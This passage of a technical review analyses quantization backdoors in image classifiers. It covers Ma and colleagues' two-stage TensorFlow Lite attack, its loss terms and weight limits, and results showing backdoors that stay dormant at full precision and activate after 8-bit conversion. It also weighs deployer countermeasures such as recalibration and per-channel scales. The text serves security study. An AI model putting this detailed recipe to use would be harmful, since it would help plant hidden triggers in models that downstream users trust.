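The 8-bit backdoor weakened as the attacker put less weight on it, while the 4-bit one stayed at 100%. The 28.3% in the last row is odd, because putting less weight on the quantized copies should, if anything, have made the full-precision model cleaner. This is another hint that results vary between runs.

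The attack on single images follows the same pattern. MobileNetV2 assigned the attacker's label to one of the ten chosen images at 8 bits, but to all ten at 4 bits.

Coarser rounding gives the attacker more room to alter the model but not more control, because it also produces large errors that the attacker hasn't arranged. At 8 bits, the ResNet18 misclassified the one class the attacker had targeted and handled the others well. Its accuracy on those other classes fell to 12.1% at 4 bits, where a clean network still scored 83.6%.

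The 4-bit version may also be too inaccurate to deploy. The backdoored MobileNetV2 for Tiny ImageNet had a 4-bit attack success rate of 97.1%, but it classified only 14.8% of clean images correctly. A clean MobileNetV2 scored just 2.0%, so neither model would be usable with this simple form of 4-bit rounding. The advantage of fewer bits matters only for networks that remain accurate enough to deploy, such as the 4-bit ResNet18 for CIFAR-10.

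### Attacking a jointly trained network

Hong and colleagues also tested their attack in federated learning, where many participants train one network together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current network to some participants, who train it on their own images and return the changes to the weights. The server then combines these changes into a new version. To protect privacy, servers often combine them in a way that hides individual contributions, which also makes a malicious contribution hard to spot.

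The experiment simulated 100 participants training an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, each with 500 different images. The attacker controlled five of the participants. The server chose ten participants at random for each round, so at least one malicious participant would take part in about 42% of rounds. All five behaved honestly for the first 2,000 rounds, until the network's accuracy had stabilized. They then trained with the malicious loss on their own images and sent back the results.

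Over the next 350 rounds, the backdoor's success rate at 4 bits rose from 20% to 81%. At full precision it stayed below 20%, and the network's accuracy remained above 78%. The attacker controlled 5% of the participants and did not see anyone else's data or updates. The honest participants kept training the network on correct labels throughout, but this did not undo the attack.

The choice of 4 bits makes the result less alarming. In the companion experiment, where the attackers tried to ruin accuracy, the network's 4-bit accuracy fell from 44% to 26%. This AlexNet had therefore lost almost half its accuracy in the conversion to 4 bits, even before the attack, and a deployer would have had little reason to use that version. An attack that worked at 8 bits would be a more realistic threat, but Hong's group quote federated learning success rates only for 4 bits. The experiment shows that a small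 minority can plant a dormant behaviour in a shared network, but it is much weaker evidence that the behaviour would reach a product.

### Reusing a compromised network for a new task

Developers often use transfer learning, which adapts an existing network instead of training one from scratch. They keep the early layers, which recognise general visual features, and retrain only the last layer to assign the new classes. A backdoor in the layers they keep could pass into the new network.

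Hong and colleagues took compromised ResNets trained on Tiny ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-10 by retraining the last layer for 10 epochs on a tenth of the training data. The accuracy attack still worked after this retraining. The adapted network scored about 74% at full precision but only 20% to 24% after quantization, while a network adapted from a clean ResNet still scored 71% at 4 bits.

The backdoor survived in a distorted form. The attacker had trained the original network to label marked images as cats, but the adapted network labeled 70% of marked CIFAR-10 images as birds. This makes sense if the compromised layers still produce unusual activations when the trigger is present, if those activations did not occur when the last layer was retrained, and if they happen to resemble that layer's features for birds more than those for any other class.

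This is a partial success for the attacker. The trigger still has a strong and consistent effect, but the attacker no longer chooses the label and would have to test the finished product to learn it. In a two-class system, such as one that accepts or rejects a face, the new label might be the harmless one.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from quantization, because Hong and colleagues don't report how often the adapted network classified marked images as birds at full precision. The ResNet18 in their main Tiny ImageNet experiment already assigned 22.1% of marked images to the target class before quantization, so the adapted network may also have had some of this bias at full precision. The accuracy result is clearer because it compares the same adapted network before and after quantization.

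Retraining only the last layer is therefore not a reliable way to clean a suspicious network, although retraining all the layers did remove the backdoor in another test.

### Networks that arrive already quantized

An attacker has to prepare for several bit widths only when someone else quantizes the model. *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains*, the paper that introduced QUASI, considers users who download networks that are already quantized. In this case, the supplier picks the format and can check the backdoor in the exact file the user will run.

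Pan and colleagues argue that people want such files because quantization takes skill, and a developer without expert knowledge can badly damage a network's accuracy. Researchers in this area usually assume nearly the opposite, that conversion takes one function call and almost no effort. Both can be true because the choice of scales matters far more for some networks than for others, as Krishnamoorthi found. People who want to run a compact network or use fewer than 8 bits have more reason to download a version that an expert has prepared.

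QUASI works on the same principle as the other attacks, and Ma and colleagues describe its training method as essentially the joint loss that Tian and colleagues used. Pan and colleagues report a success rate near 100%, but in a comparison of rival attacks, Ma and colleagues list its worst result as 82.0%, for a VGG13 network trained on DermaMNIST, a collection of small images of skin lesions.

A dormant backdoor seems pointless at first in this case, because the user receives the quantized file with the backdoor already active. An ordinary backdoor would do the same damage. Pan and colleagues also say that almost no working method existed for checking a quantized network, which would make concealment even less necessary.

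Attackers hide the backdoor to avoid blame. Suppose a camera misclassifies people who wear a certain badge, and its manufacturer suspects the network it downloaded. The network's supplier can point to the full-precision original, which classifies the same pictures correctly. The fault then looks like an accident of quantization or tampering after the file's release.

This defence works only if the investigator examines just the full-precision model. Because normal quantization activates the backdoor, the investigator could quantize the original again with a trusted tool and settings like the supplier's. If the new copy also misclassified people with the badge, the fault would lie in the supplier's weights. Ordinary rounding error would be an unlikely explanation, since it rarely sends nearly every marked image to one class without affecting other images. But the investigator would need to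 know the trigger or have kept some of the misclassified pictures.

The supplier could make a second conversion harder by withholding the original model or the details of the first conversion. If the original is available, a second conversion would also distinguish QUASI from the malicious converter that Chen and colleagues describe. A backdoor hidden in the original weights would return, while one added by the converter would disappear.

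## How did the two-stage attack on TensorFlow Lite work?

A dormant backdoor requires the same weights to behave differently before and after quantization, and the attacks described so far trained both behaviours at once. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Models*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) first tried this approach, then abandoned it and split the training into two stages. The first stage produces a network with an ordinary backdoor, which survives quantization. The second removes the backdoor from the full-precision model but keeps each weight so close to its first-stage value that the converter should still produce the same integers, so the quantized model keeps the backdoor.

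The preprint dates from August 2021. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2023 as *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*. It describes the same two-stage method and includes more experiments.

### The failed attempt at joint training

The joint loss had the same four terms as the one Tian and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues tried it on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. After about 50 epochs, the backdoor in the 8-bit copy began to work, just as the copy's accuracy on clean images started to fall. Accuracy and attack success rate then swung widely from one epoch to the next. The attack success rate never settled at a high level, and the two were rarely high together, so there was no good time to stop training.

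Ma and colleagues explain that the terms of the loss conflict. The neuron with 100 weights from the earlier example shows how this can happen. Its quantization step is 0.1, half its weights are +0.051 and the other half are −0.049. The trigger gives an output of 0.1 at full precision and 5.0 after rounding. Suppose the next update, meant to improve the full-precision model, lowers every weight by 0.002. The full-precision output becomes −0.1, which is still harmless. But the weights are now 0.049 and −0.051, which round to 0 and −0.1, so the quantized output drops to −5.0 and the backdoor is gone.

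Joint training tends to move weights just past the midpoint between two quantization levels, because rounding changes a weight most there. Near a midpoint, a tiny update can change the integer a weight rounds to, which moves the quantized weight by a whole step. The loss terms for the quantized copy then have to correct the resulting errors, and this disturbs the full-precision model again.

The failed attempt doesn't rule out joint training. Tian and colleagues had similar trouble with the same type of network and the same dataset until they rounded only the later layers during training. Ma and colleagues say they attacked all layers in every experiment, so they probably tried joint training only in its least reliable form. They also softened their verdict, calling the attempt a failure in the preprint but inefficient and notably unstable in the revised version.

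### Stage one: an ordinary backdoor with tidy weights

The first stage follows the usual recipe for a backdoor, with a white square of 6 by 6 pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Write $f_1$ for the network at this stage, $D$ for the clean training images and $D_t$ for the marked and relabelled ones. The main loss is:

$$L_1 = \sum_{x \in D} \ell(f_1(x), y) + \sum_{x_{\mathrm{tr}} \in D_t} \ell(f_1(x_{\mathrm{tr}}), t)$$

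The attacker also prepares the weights for the second stage by moving them towards grid points. Let $u_i$ be weight $i$ measured in quantization steps, which is the weight divided by its scale factor (plus the zero-point, if there is one). A weight of 0.27 on a grid with a step of 0.005 has $u = 54.0$. The additional term is:

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big|u_i - \mathrm{round}(u_i)\big| - 0.5 \Big)^2$$

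Here $n$ is the number of weights, and the expression inside the bars is the distance to the nearest grid point, which is between 0 and 0.5. A weight exactly on a grid point contributes −0.25 before averaging, the lowest possible value, while a weight at 10.4 steps contributes −0.01. Minimising the loss therefore tends to move weights towards grid points. The total loss for the first stage is $L_1 + L_2$.

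The penalty pulls each weight toward the nearest grid point with a strength proportional to $1 - 2d$, where $d$ is the distance to that point. A weight at 10.1 therefore gets four times as strong a pull as one at 10.4, and a weight at 10.5 gets none. Because the pull is weakest on the weights farthest from the grid, which most need moving, some of them may stay near a midpoint. Even so, Ma and colleagues found on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 that the second stage ran more smoothly with the penalty than without it.

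After this stage, the backdoor is active in both versions of the network. In the main experiments, the nine full-precision models each assigned between 99.78% and 100% of marked images to the target class.

### Stage two: removing the backdoor before rounding

The attacker now continues to train the network, but on marked images that carry their correct labels. Ma and colleagues call this set of images a cover dataset, $D_c$. Write $f_2$ for the network in this stage. The loss for its behaviour is:

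$$L_3 = \sum_{x \in D} \ell(f_2(x), y) + \sum_{x_{\mathrm{tr}} \in D_c} \ell(f_2(x_{\mathrm{tr}}), y)$$

On its own, this would simply remove the backdoor, from the quantized model as well. To prevent that, the attacker adds a term that compares the integers $q$ and the scale factors $s$ with those of the stage-one network:

$$L_4 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(q_i^{(2)} - q_i^{(1)}\big)^2 + \big\lVert s^{(2)} - s^{(1)} \big\rVert^2$$

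The total is $L_3 + \lambda L_4$, with $\lambda = 1$ in all the experiments. If $L_4$ is zero, the two networks have the same integers and the same scales, so their quantized weights are identical.

The neuron with 100 weights can be built this way too. Suppose that after the first stage, 50 of its weights are 0.1 and the other 50 are zero, all on the grid. The trigger gives an output of 5.0, so the backdoor is active. The second stage then lowers every weight by 0.049, just under half a step. The weights become 0.051 and −0.049, and the output falls to 0.1. Rounding returns the weights to 0.1 and zero, and the output to 5.0. The weights are the same as in the earlier example, but here the attacker started with an active backdoor and then hid it, instead of looking for weights that satisfied both versions from the start.

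This is an easier problem than joint training, where every update has to balance four requirements, two of which concern the model after its weights are rounded. In the second stage, the quantized model already behaves as the attacker wants and only has to stay as it is. The other two requirements concern the full-precision model, where ordinary gradients work. Garg and colleagues had already shown that tiny, limited changes to a network's weights can plant a backdoor, and the second stage uses similarly small changes to remove one from the full-precision model.

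### How far can a weight move?

Ma and colleagues found that with the penalty $L_4$ alone, small changes accumulated during the second stage and gradually weakened the backdoor in the quantized model. One likely reason is that the penalty is an average. If 1% of the weights move to a neighbouring integer, the first part of $L_4$ rises by only 0.01, so training can still favour those moves if they improve the full-precision model.

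They therefore used projected gradient descent to set a hard limit on how far each weight could move from its stage-one value. After each ordinary update, the program moves any weight that has passed the limit back to it. Researchers more often use this method to alter images, where the limit keeps the changes too small for people to notice.

The limit matters even with small updates. Ma and colleagues trained with Adam in batches of 32 images, at a learning rate of 0.0005 in the first stage and 0.00001 in the second. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. On a grid with a step of 0.005, a weight that moved steadily in one direction during the second stage would cover half a step in about 250 updates. One epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 1,563 updates, so without a limit such a weight could round to a different integer well before the end of the first epoch.

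The limit for the weights is half a quantization step in either direction. The table shows how this limit applies to different starting positions, measured in steps.

| Weight after stage one | Allowed range in stage two | Possible integers after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 54.0 | 53.5 to 54.5 | 54 |
| 10.4 | 9.9 to 10.9 | 10 or 11 |
| 10.0 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 10 |

The guarantee is exact only for weights that start on a grid point. A weight that starts at 54.0 can move anywhere in its allowed range and still round to 54, but one that starts at 10.4 can move past 10.5 and round to 11 instead of 10. The share of the allowed range that rounds to a different integer equals the weight's starting distance from the nearest grid point, which is 40% for the weight at 10.4. If the weights were spread evenly between grid points, the average would be 25%.

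This is why the first stage includes the rounding penalty. If the penalty moves the weight from 10.4 to about 10.0 before the second stage begins, the allowed range matches the rounding interval, 9.5 to 10.5. If the penalty leaves a weight near the midpoint between two integers, the attacker has to rely on $L_4$ to discourage a change in the integer it rounds to.

It would be simpler to centre the allowed range on the rounded value instead of the original one. The weight at 10.4 could then move between 9.5 and 10.5. No weight could round to a different integer as long as the scale stayed the same, so the rounding penalty would not be needed to prevent this.

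### Why the scale factors can't move at all

The scale factors are not allowed to change at all, because even a small change would affect every weight that shares the scale. The largest weights would be the most likely to round to different integers.

The layer from the first section has a largest weight of 0.635 and a step of 0.005, so a weight of 0.27 is 54 steps from zero. If the largest weight grew by 1% during the second stage, the step would grow to 0.00505. The weight of 0.27 would then be about 53.47 steps from zero and would round to 53, even though the weight itself hadn't changed. A weight of 0.05 would go from 10 to 9.9 steps and still round to 10.

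The converter calculates the scale from the largest weight, so keeping the scale fixed requires leaving that weight unchanged and letting no other weight exceed it. This restricts the attacker very little, because it fixes only one weight per scale factor.

Ma and colleagues compared different settings on the ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. The backdoor in the quantized model remained stable only when they both limited weight changes to half a quantization step and kept the scales fixed. With the other settings, the backdoor's success rate in the quantized model fell while the second stage was removing the backdoor from the full-precision model.

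The attack leaves the biases alone. These are constants that a layer adds to its sums. TensorFlow Lite stores them as 32-bit integers, so they would give the attacker less rounding error to exploit than the weights do, and the weights were enough.

### Simulating 8-bit arithmetic on a laptop

An attacker who wants to track the hidden backdoor during training has to run the quantized model many times. That was impractical on the test laptop, where TensorFlow Lite took 83 hours for a single pass through the CIFAR-10 training images. Ma and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, which would have taken almost a year at that speed.

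They attribute the delay to the computer's processor, which they say does not directly support integer-only arithmetic. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary laptop processors have integer instructions and PyTorch has an 8-bit mode designed for them. The software is a likelier cause, since Google designed TensorFlow Lite for phones and small devices and had probably not optimised its 8-bit routines for laptops.

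The floating-point emulator solved this problem by imitating each layer's arithmetic. In a TensorFlow Lite layer, the program multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights. The products are too large for 8 bits, so the program sums them as 32-bit integers, adds the bias, and rescales the total to 8 bits for the next layer. The emulator rounds the inputs and weights in the same way but stores the resulting integers as floating-point numbers, so an input of 5.3 becomes 5.0 instead of the integer 5. Storing the integers this way loses no precision, since a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every 8-bit integer exactly, and it lets the computer use its fast floating-point routines for the multiplications.

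With the emulator, each epoch takes about 2 minutes, so 100 epochs would take a little over three hours. Ma and colleagues note that larger batches would shorten this further.

The paper presents the emulator as necessary for calculating the loss. The joint loss clearly needs it, because it includes the quantized model's predictions, but the losses for the two-stage attack, as printed, don't include them. $L_1$ and $L_3$ use the full-precision model's predictions, while $L_2$ and $L_4$ use only its weights, integers and scales. An attacker could in principle train with these losses and run the quantized model only at the end, to check that the backdoor works. The emulator would then mainly be useful for monitoring the backdoor during training and for testing defences on the quantized model.

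### Results on nine networks

Ma and colleagues attacked VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and MNIST (70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits). They converted the finished networks with TensorFlow Lite's standard tool, which quantized both weights and activations to 8 bits. Each accuracy cell below gives the accuracy of a normally trained network, then that of the attacked one.

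| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, full precision | Clean accuracy, 8 bits | Attack success, full precision | Attack success, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG16 | 99.69%, 99.27% | 99.68%, 99.55% | 1.04% | 99.26% |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 99.72%, 99.41% | 99.71%, 99.65% | 0.24% | 100.00% |
| MNIST, ResNet50 | 99.71%, 99.50% | 99.71%, 99.68% | 0.22% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.79%, 92.39% | 91.85%, 92.08% | 0.81% | 99.35% |
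| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.44%, 93.93% | 93.39%, 93.47% | 0.63% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 93.58%, 94.23% | 93.58%, 93.80% | 0.50% | 99.78% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 98.68%, 98.65% | 98.67%, 98.85% | 0.41% | 98.79% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 98.84%, 98.67% | 98.83%, 98.68% | 0.25% | 99.84% |
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 99.15%, 98.65% | 99.13%, 99.11% | 0.27% | 99.52% |

In all nine networks, conversion raised the attack's success rate from about 1% or less to at least 98.79%. The second stage preserved the backdoor, with final success rates within one percentage point of those the full-precision models had reached after the first stage.

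A buyer would not have noticed the attack by checking clean accuracy. The attacked full-precision models were at most 0.5 points less accurate than normal ones, and on CIFAR-10 all three were slightly more accurate. The second stage may explain this gain, since further training at a much lower learning rate often improves a network a little.

Quantization had a small effect on the attacked networks' accuracy, changing it by up to 0.46 points, compared with at most 0.06 points for normal networks. On MNIST and GTSRB, it made the attacked networks more accurate. The method should produce a larger change than normal because the quantized model is essentially the network from the first stage, while the full-precision model has also been through the second, so the two differ by more than ordinary rounding.

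Ma and colleagues argue that the small success rates at full precision come from ordinary mistakes, not the backdoor. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. The attacked ResNet18 misclassified 6.07% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.67% of images would be assigned to the target class, and the measured rate for marked images was 0.63%.

The explanation doesn't work for VGG16 on MNIST. That network misclassified only 0.73% of clean images in total, yet it assigned 1.04% of marked images to the target class. Either a trace of the backdoor remained or the white square itself caused some errors. An effect this small would be hard to notice, even for a tester who knew the trigger.

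### Is it more stable than joint training?

Ma and colleagues present stability as the main advantage of their method. In the revised version of their paper, they report negligible variation across ten repetitions of the attack. The strongest evidence is in the appendix, where they trained 20 attacked VGG16 networks on each of the three datasets to test a backdoor detector. In all 60 networks, the success rate was below 1% before quantization and above 99% afterwards. If one run in twenty normally failed, there would be only about a 5% chance of 60 successes in a row.

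At least one other group, Li and colleagues, has made the method work. They used it on three separately trained ResNet-18 networks for their experiments on the direction of rounding.

The comparison with Tian and colleagues is less reliable. The preprint quotes two of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: a success rate of 42.3 ± 46.6%, and 80.0 ± 37.2% with "further optimization strategies" such as attacking only the later layers. These results come from different attacks. The 42.3% is for the standard attack with all layers rounded during training, and the 80.0% is for the distilled attack, which also trains the model to imitate a clean model's outputs. Quoting them together makes 80.0% look like the best that joint training could achieve, but the standard attack reached 99.1 ± 1.3% when Tian and colleagues rounded only the later layers.

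The revised version gives a newer figure of 88.4 ± 27.8%, also from the distilled attack, and describes it as the result of attacking only the last convolutional layer. This doesn't match the preprint by Tian and colleagues, where the part of the network rounded during training includes five convolutional layers in ResNet-18, several blocks in MobileNet, and every layer in VGG-16.

The standard attack is the fairer comparison because it has exactly the same four goals as the two-stage attack. The table covers the four combinations of network and dataset that both groups tested. The accuracy columns show how much the attacked full-precision model differed in accuracy from a normal network trained by the same group.

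| Dataset and network | Joint training, attack success | Joint training, change in accuracy | Two stages, attack success | Two stages, change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.8 ± 0.1% | −2.5 points | 99.35% | +0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.1 ± 1.3% | −1.4 points | 99.71% | +0.5 points |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 99.8 ± 0.1% | −0.7 points | 98.79% | 0.0 points |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | −0.6 points | 99.84% | −0.2 points |

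On these networks, joint training was just as successful as the two-stage attack and also varied little between runs. The two-stage attack has a clearer advantage in accuracy. Joint training could avoid most of the accuracy loss through distillation, but then some runs failed. The two-stage attack kept both accuracy and attack success high, and it didn't require the attacker to work out which layers to round during training. The difference in toolkits probably doesn't explain these advantages, because the two-stage attack also succeeded against PyTorch Mobile.

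The two-stage attack's greater stability mainly saves time for an attacker who can test each network before releasing it, because the first network trained this way should work.

That expectation is best supported for large networks. Ma and colleagues list the worst result of each rival method, and for Tian and colleagues they give 82.7%, for MobileNet on GTSRB. Ma and colleagues didn't attack MobileNet themselves. They also describe ResNet18 as the deepest network in the earlier experiments and point to their own success on ResNet50. But MobileNetV2, which Tian and colleagues attacked, has more than 50 layers.

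The gap matters because Ma and colleagues expect networks with more weights to be more vulnerable. A compact network gives the second stage fewer weights for hiding the backdoor, and it is also the kind of network developers are most likely to put on a small device.

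## Does the backdoor survive the deployer's own choices?

The attacker chooses the weights, but the deployer runs the converter and can change most of its settings. Some settings change the grid of values that the weights round to, while others change only the grid for the activations. The attacks depend mainly on how the weights round, so changing the weight grid is more likely to disable the backdoor.

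A 3% change in the step is enough to disable the backdoor in the neuron with 100 weights, half at 0.051 and half at −0.049. With the original step of 0.1, the trigger produces an output of 5.0 after rounding. With a step of 0.097, the second half round to −0.097 instead of 0 and cancel the first half, so the output is 0. With a step of 0.103, all 100 weights round to 0, and the output is again 0. A backdoor in a real network probably survives larger changes, because not all of the network's weights lie so close to a midpoint between two rounding levels.

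### Calibration images

Calibration images don't affect the integer weights, but they can weaken a backdoor. Suppose the next layer responds to the example neuron only when its output exceeds 2.5, and the calibration images produce no value above 2.0 in the neuron's own layer. The grid then ends at 2.0, which clips the trigger's 5.0 to 2.0 and keeps the backdoor inactive.

Tian and colleagues converted the networks they had already attacked again, using other calibration sets of 1,000 images each. The similar sets were CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 networks and Chinese traffic signs for the networks trained on German signs. The dissimilar set for both was photographs of house numbers. The table gives the preprint's average attack success rates over five networks, with standard deviations for the new sets.

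| Dataset and network | Standard attack, training images | Standard, similar images | Standard, house numbers | Distilled attack, training images | Distilled, similar images | Distilled, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.8% | 97.7 ± 4.3% | 61.7 ± 35.5% | 99.7% | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 94.7 ± 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 98.0 ± 2.8% | 63.5 ± 30.3% | 80.0% | 78.9 ± 36.7% | 68.7 ± 34.0% |
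| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 98.4% | 97.3 ± 4.6% | 68.4 ± 29.0% | 99.8% | 99.8 ± 0.1% | 96.1 ± 4.1% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 99.8% | 99.7 ± 0.3% | 76.0 ± 32.3% | 88.1% | 79.4 ± 35.6% | 56.5 ± 37.3% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 99.8 ± 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 98.9 ± 1.2% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 96.6% | 81.2 ± 37.4% | 88.7 ± 22.1% | 73.9% | 60.4 ± 43.2% | 67.8 ± 32.6% |

Calibrating with similar images made little difference to the backdoor in most settings. House numbers weakened it more, though they barely affected it in ResNet-18 on GTSRB. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed with any of the calibration sets, so the deployer could not tell from an accuracy test that the calibration images were unusual or that they had weakened a backdoor.

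MobileNet on GTSRB seems to break the pattern, because Chinese traffic signs weakened the backdoor more than house numbers did. A single fragile network could explain this. In the standard attack, the averages and standard deviations are consistent with four networks near 100% in all three tests and a fifth at about 84% with training images, 6% with Chinese signs and 45% with house numbers. A single fragile network can't explain the standard attack's results on CIFAR-10. One complete failure among five networks would still leave an average of about 80%, so house numbers must have weakened the backdoor in at least two of the five networks of each type.

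The preprint describes similar trends for the standard and distilled attacks, but on CIFAR-10 the drops differ greatly in size. The standard attack loses 30 to 38 points when the calibration images are house numbers, while the distilled attack loses only 4 to 11. An attacker who expects unusual calibration images therefore has a reason to prefer distillation on CIFAR-10, even though it sometimes fails in training.

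Ma and colleagues found no such weakness in their two-stage attack. They converted a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 using 100 calibration images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB, and the attack success rates were 99.99%, 99.70% and 100%, respectively. Accuracy on clean images was 92.69% with CIFAR-10 images, 91.39% with CIFAR-100 and 90.89% with GTSRB, so changing the calibration dataset affected clean accuracy more than it affected the backdoor.

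The difference is large. On the same task and type of network, Tian's standard attack averaged 63.5% with its dissimilar set. Neither group's training loss accounted for the deployer's activation ranges, so that can't explain the difference.

One plausible reason is that the two-stage attack produces a stronger hidden response, because it trains its backdoor without the full-precision terms that compete with it in joint training. A jointly trained backdoor may clear the threshold by a smaller margin, so that a little clipping or a coarser activation grid would stop it.

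But the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. One used traffic signs and the other used house numbers, 100 images can give a narrower range than 1,000, and TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch may choose different ranges from the same activations. Ma and colleagues also tested only one network, while Tian's group tested 30 for each version of their attack, and several of those 30 also stayed near 100%. A fair comparison would convert both groups' networks with the same tool and the same images, but Ma and colleagues compared their results only with Tian's published figures.

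### Other modes in TensorFlow Lite

Ma and colleagues prepared their networks for full integer quantization, with 8-bit weights and activations. They then converted the same CIFAR-10 networks in two other ways, without retraining. One keeps the activations as 16-bit integers, and the other is dynamic range quantization, which needs no calibration set.

| Network | 16-bit activations: clean accuracy | 16-bit activations: attack success | Dynamic range: clean accuracy | Dynamic range: attack success |
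|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.10% | 99.38% | 92.01% | 99.40% |
| ResNet18 | 93.49% | 99.71% | 93.53% | 99.71% |
| ResNet50 | 93.82% | 99.80% | 93.86% | 99.81% |

All six success rates are within 0.05 points of those for full integer quantization. Ma and colleagues explain that the three modes round the weights in the same way and differ only in how they treat the activations. The integer weights, which carry the backdoor, are therefore identical. Identical weights don't guarantee that the backdoor survives, since Tian's calibration results show that activations alone can weaken one. But finer or better-fitted activation ranges should, if anything, help the attacker.

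Ma and colleagues didn't report a test of float-16 quantization, TensorFlow Lite's floating-point option, but it would probably leave the backdoor dormant. Near 0.05, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so rounding would change the example neuron's output by less than 0.002. The attacker needs a change of several units. A deployer whose hardware can handle 16-bit floating-point numbers could choose this option and give up some of the savings in memory and time.

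### Two PyTorch back ends

PyTorch Mobile uses one of two libraries for integer arithmetic, fbgemm on the x86 processors in PCs or qnnpack on the ARM processors in phones. Ma and colleagues backdoored a VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and tested it with both. The attack success rate was 0.7% at full precision. After quantization, it rose to 99.51% with fbgemm and 99.52% with qnnpack. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92.6% throughout.

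Ma and colleagues say that the two back ends quantize the weights differently, so shared weight rounding doesn't explain this result. They don't describe the difference, but by default PyTorch uses one weight scale per filter with fbgemm and one per layer with qnnpack. The results list only one full-precision model, which suggests that the same network worked on both. If so, and if Ma's group kept the defaults, this backdoor survived a change in how the weights are rounded. If they prepared a separate network for each back end, the experiment shows only that an attacker can target either one.

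Tian and colleagues' code supports both back ends, but they gave priority to experiments with qnnpack, since phones have more need of compression.

### One scale per layer or one per filter

Hong and colleagues tested this choice, although for a different kind of attack. They trained networks to lose accuracy after quantization with either per-layer or per-channel scales, then quantized each network both ways. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results when the deployer's choice differed from the attacker's. Each cell shows clean accuracy at 8 bits, then at 4 bits. Low accuracy means the attack worked, and random guessing would give 10%.

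| Network | No attack | Attacker per-layer, deployer per-channel | Attacker per-channel, deployer per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.2%, 74.8% | 80.9%, 29.7% | 10.0%, 53.4% |
| VGG16 | 84.6%, 73.0% | 82.5%, 13.0% | 10.6%, 10.7% |
| ResNet18 | 93.6%, 85.8% | 93.2%, 15.8% | 10.2%, 51.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4%, 71.0% | 10.0%, 10.0% | 10.0%, 28.3% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that an attack prepared for per-channel scales works under both schemes, while one prepared for per-layer scales doesn't transfer to per-channel scales. At 8 bits, the per-layer attack did fail to transfer on three of the four networks, but at 4 bits it transferred on all four. The per-channel attack didn't always transfer either. On ResNet18, its success rate under per-layer conversion was 10.2% at 8 bits but 78.7% at 7 bits.

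Quantization step size explains most of this. A filter with small weights has much smaller steps when it uses its own scale instead of the layer's, so per-channel conversion removes most of the rounding error that an attacker who planned for per-layer conversion relied on. Only a filter that contains the layer's largest weight keeps the same grid. At 4 bits, even the per-channel steps are large enough to disrupt the network.

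MobileNetV2's accuracy was 10.0% at every bit width from 8 to 4, although the per-layer attack should have transferred badly to it. Krishnamoorthi's results for MobileNet-v1 suggest that filters in compact networks can have very different ranges, which should make the two grids differ more than usual. Perhaps the malicious training left this network so fragile that almost any rounding broke it.

These results apply only partly to backdoors. Where 8-bit per-channel rounding barely changes a network that an attacker trained to lose accuracy when quantized, it probably would not activate a backdoor either. The transfer from per-channel to per-layer scales is weaker evidence that a backdoor would also transfer, because large rounding errors that the attacker did not plan can ruin accuracy without sending images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

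Hong and colleagues trained and tested their backdoors with per-layer scales, so the 8-bit success rates above 94% may not hold for a deployer who chooses per-channel scales. But the group notes that PyTorch and TensorFlow support per-channel quantization by default, so a sensible attacker would prepare for it.

### Quantizers that reduce rounding error

Some deployers use a converter that works harder to preserve accuracy. Hong and colleagues tried three such methods on their attacked networks:

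- **OCS** deals with outliers among the weights, so that a few large values don't coarsen the grid for the rest.
- **ACIQ** limits outliers among the activations.
- **OMSE** chooses the scale factors that minimise the squared quantization error in both weights and activations.

For the backdoor in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the main text and the supplement give incompatible results.

| Method | Attack success at 8 bits, main text | Attack success at 8 bits, supplement | Attack success at 4 bits, main text | Attack success at 4 bits, supplement |
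|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCS | 99.7% | 99.3% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| ACIQ | 99.4% | 12.0% | 74.4% | 96.0% |
| OMSE | 25.0% | 97.7% | not reported | not reported |

According to the paper's main text, OMSE weakens the backdoor and ACIQ doesn't, but the supplement reports the opposite. The later version, which combines the two parts in one file, contains the same contradiction. Swapping the labels wouldn't resolve it, because the numbers don't match and neither part gives a 4-bit result for OMSE.

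The two sets of results seem to come from different networks. At full precision, the backdoor's success rate was 12.8% in the main text's ResNet18 and 11.3% in the supplement's. The 11.3% rate matches that of the network in Hong's main backdoor experiment, which the group prepared with per-layer scales.

That may explain the ACIQ results. Hong and colleagues applied ACIQ with per-channel weight scales, and they say that for these transfer tests they retrained networks with the granularity each method's inventors had used. If the main text reports a network retrained this way, its backdoor should work with ACIQ, as it did. The supplement's network would then be one trained for per-layer quantization but quantized per channel, so its backdoor should fail at 8 bits and may still work at 4. Its success rates of 12.0% at 8 bits and 96.0% at 4 bits fit that pattern.

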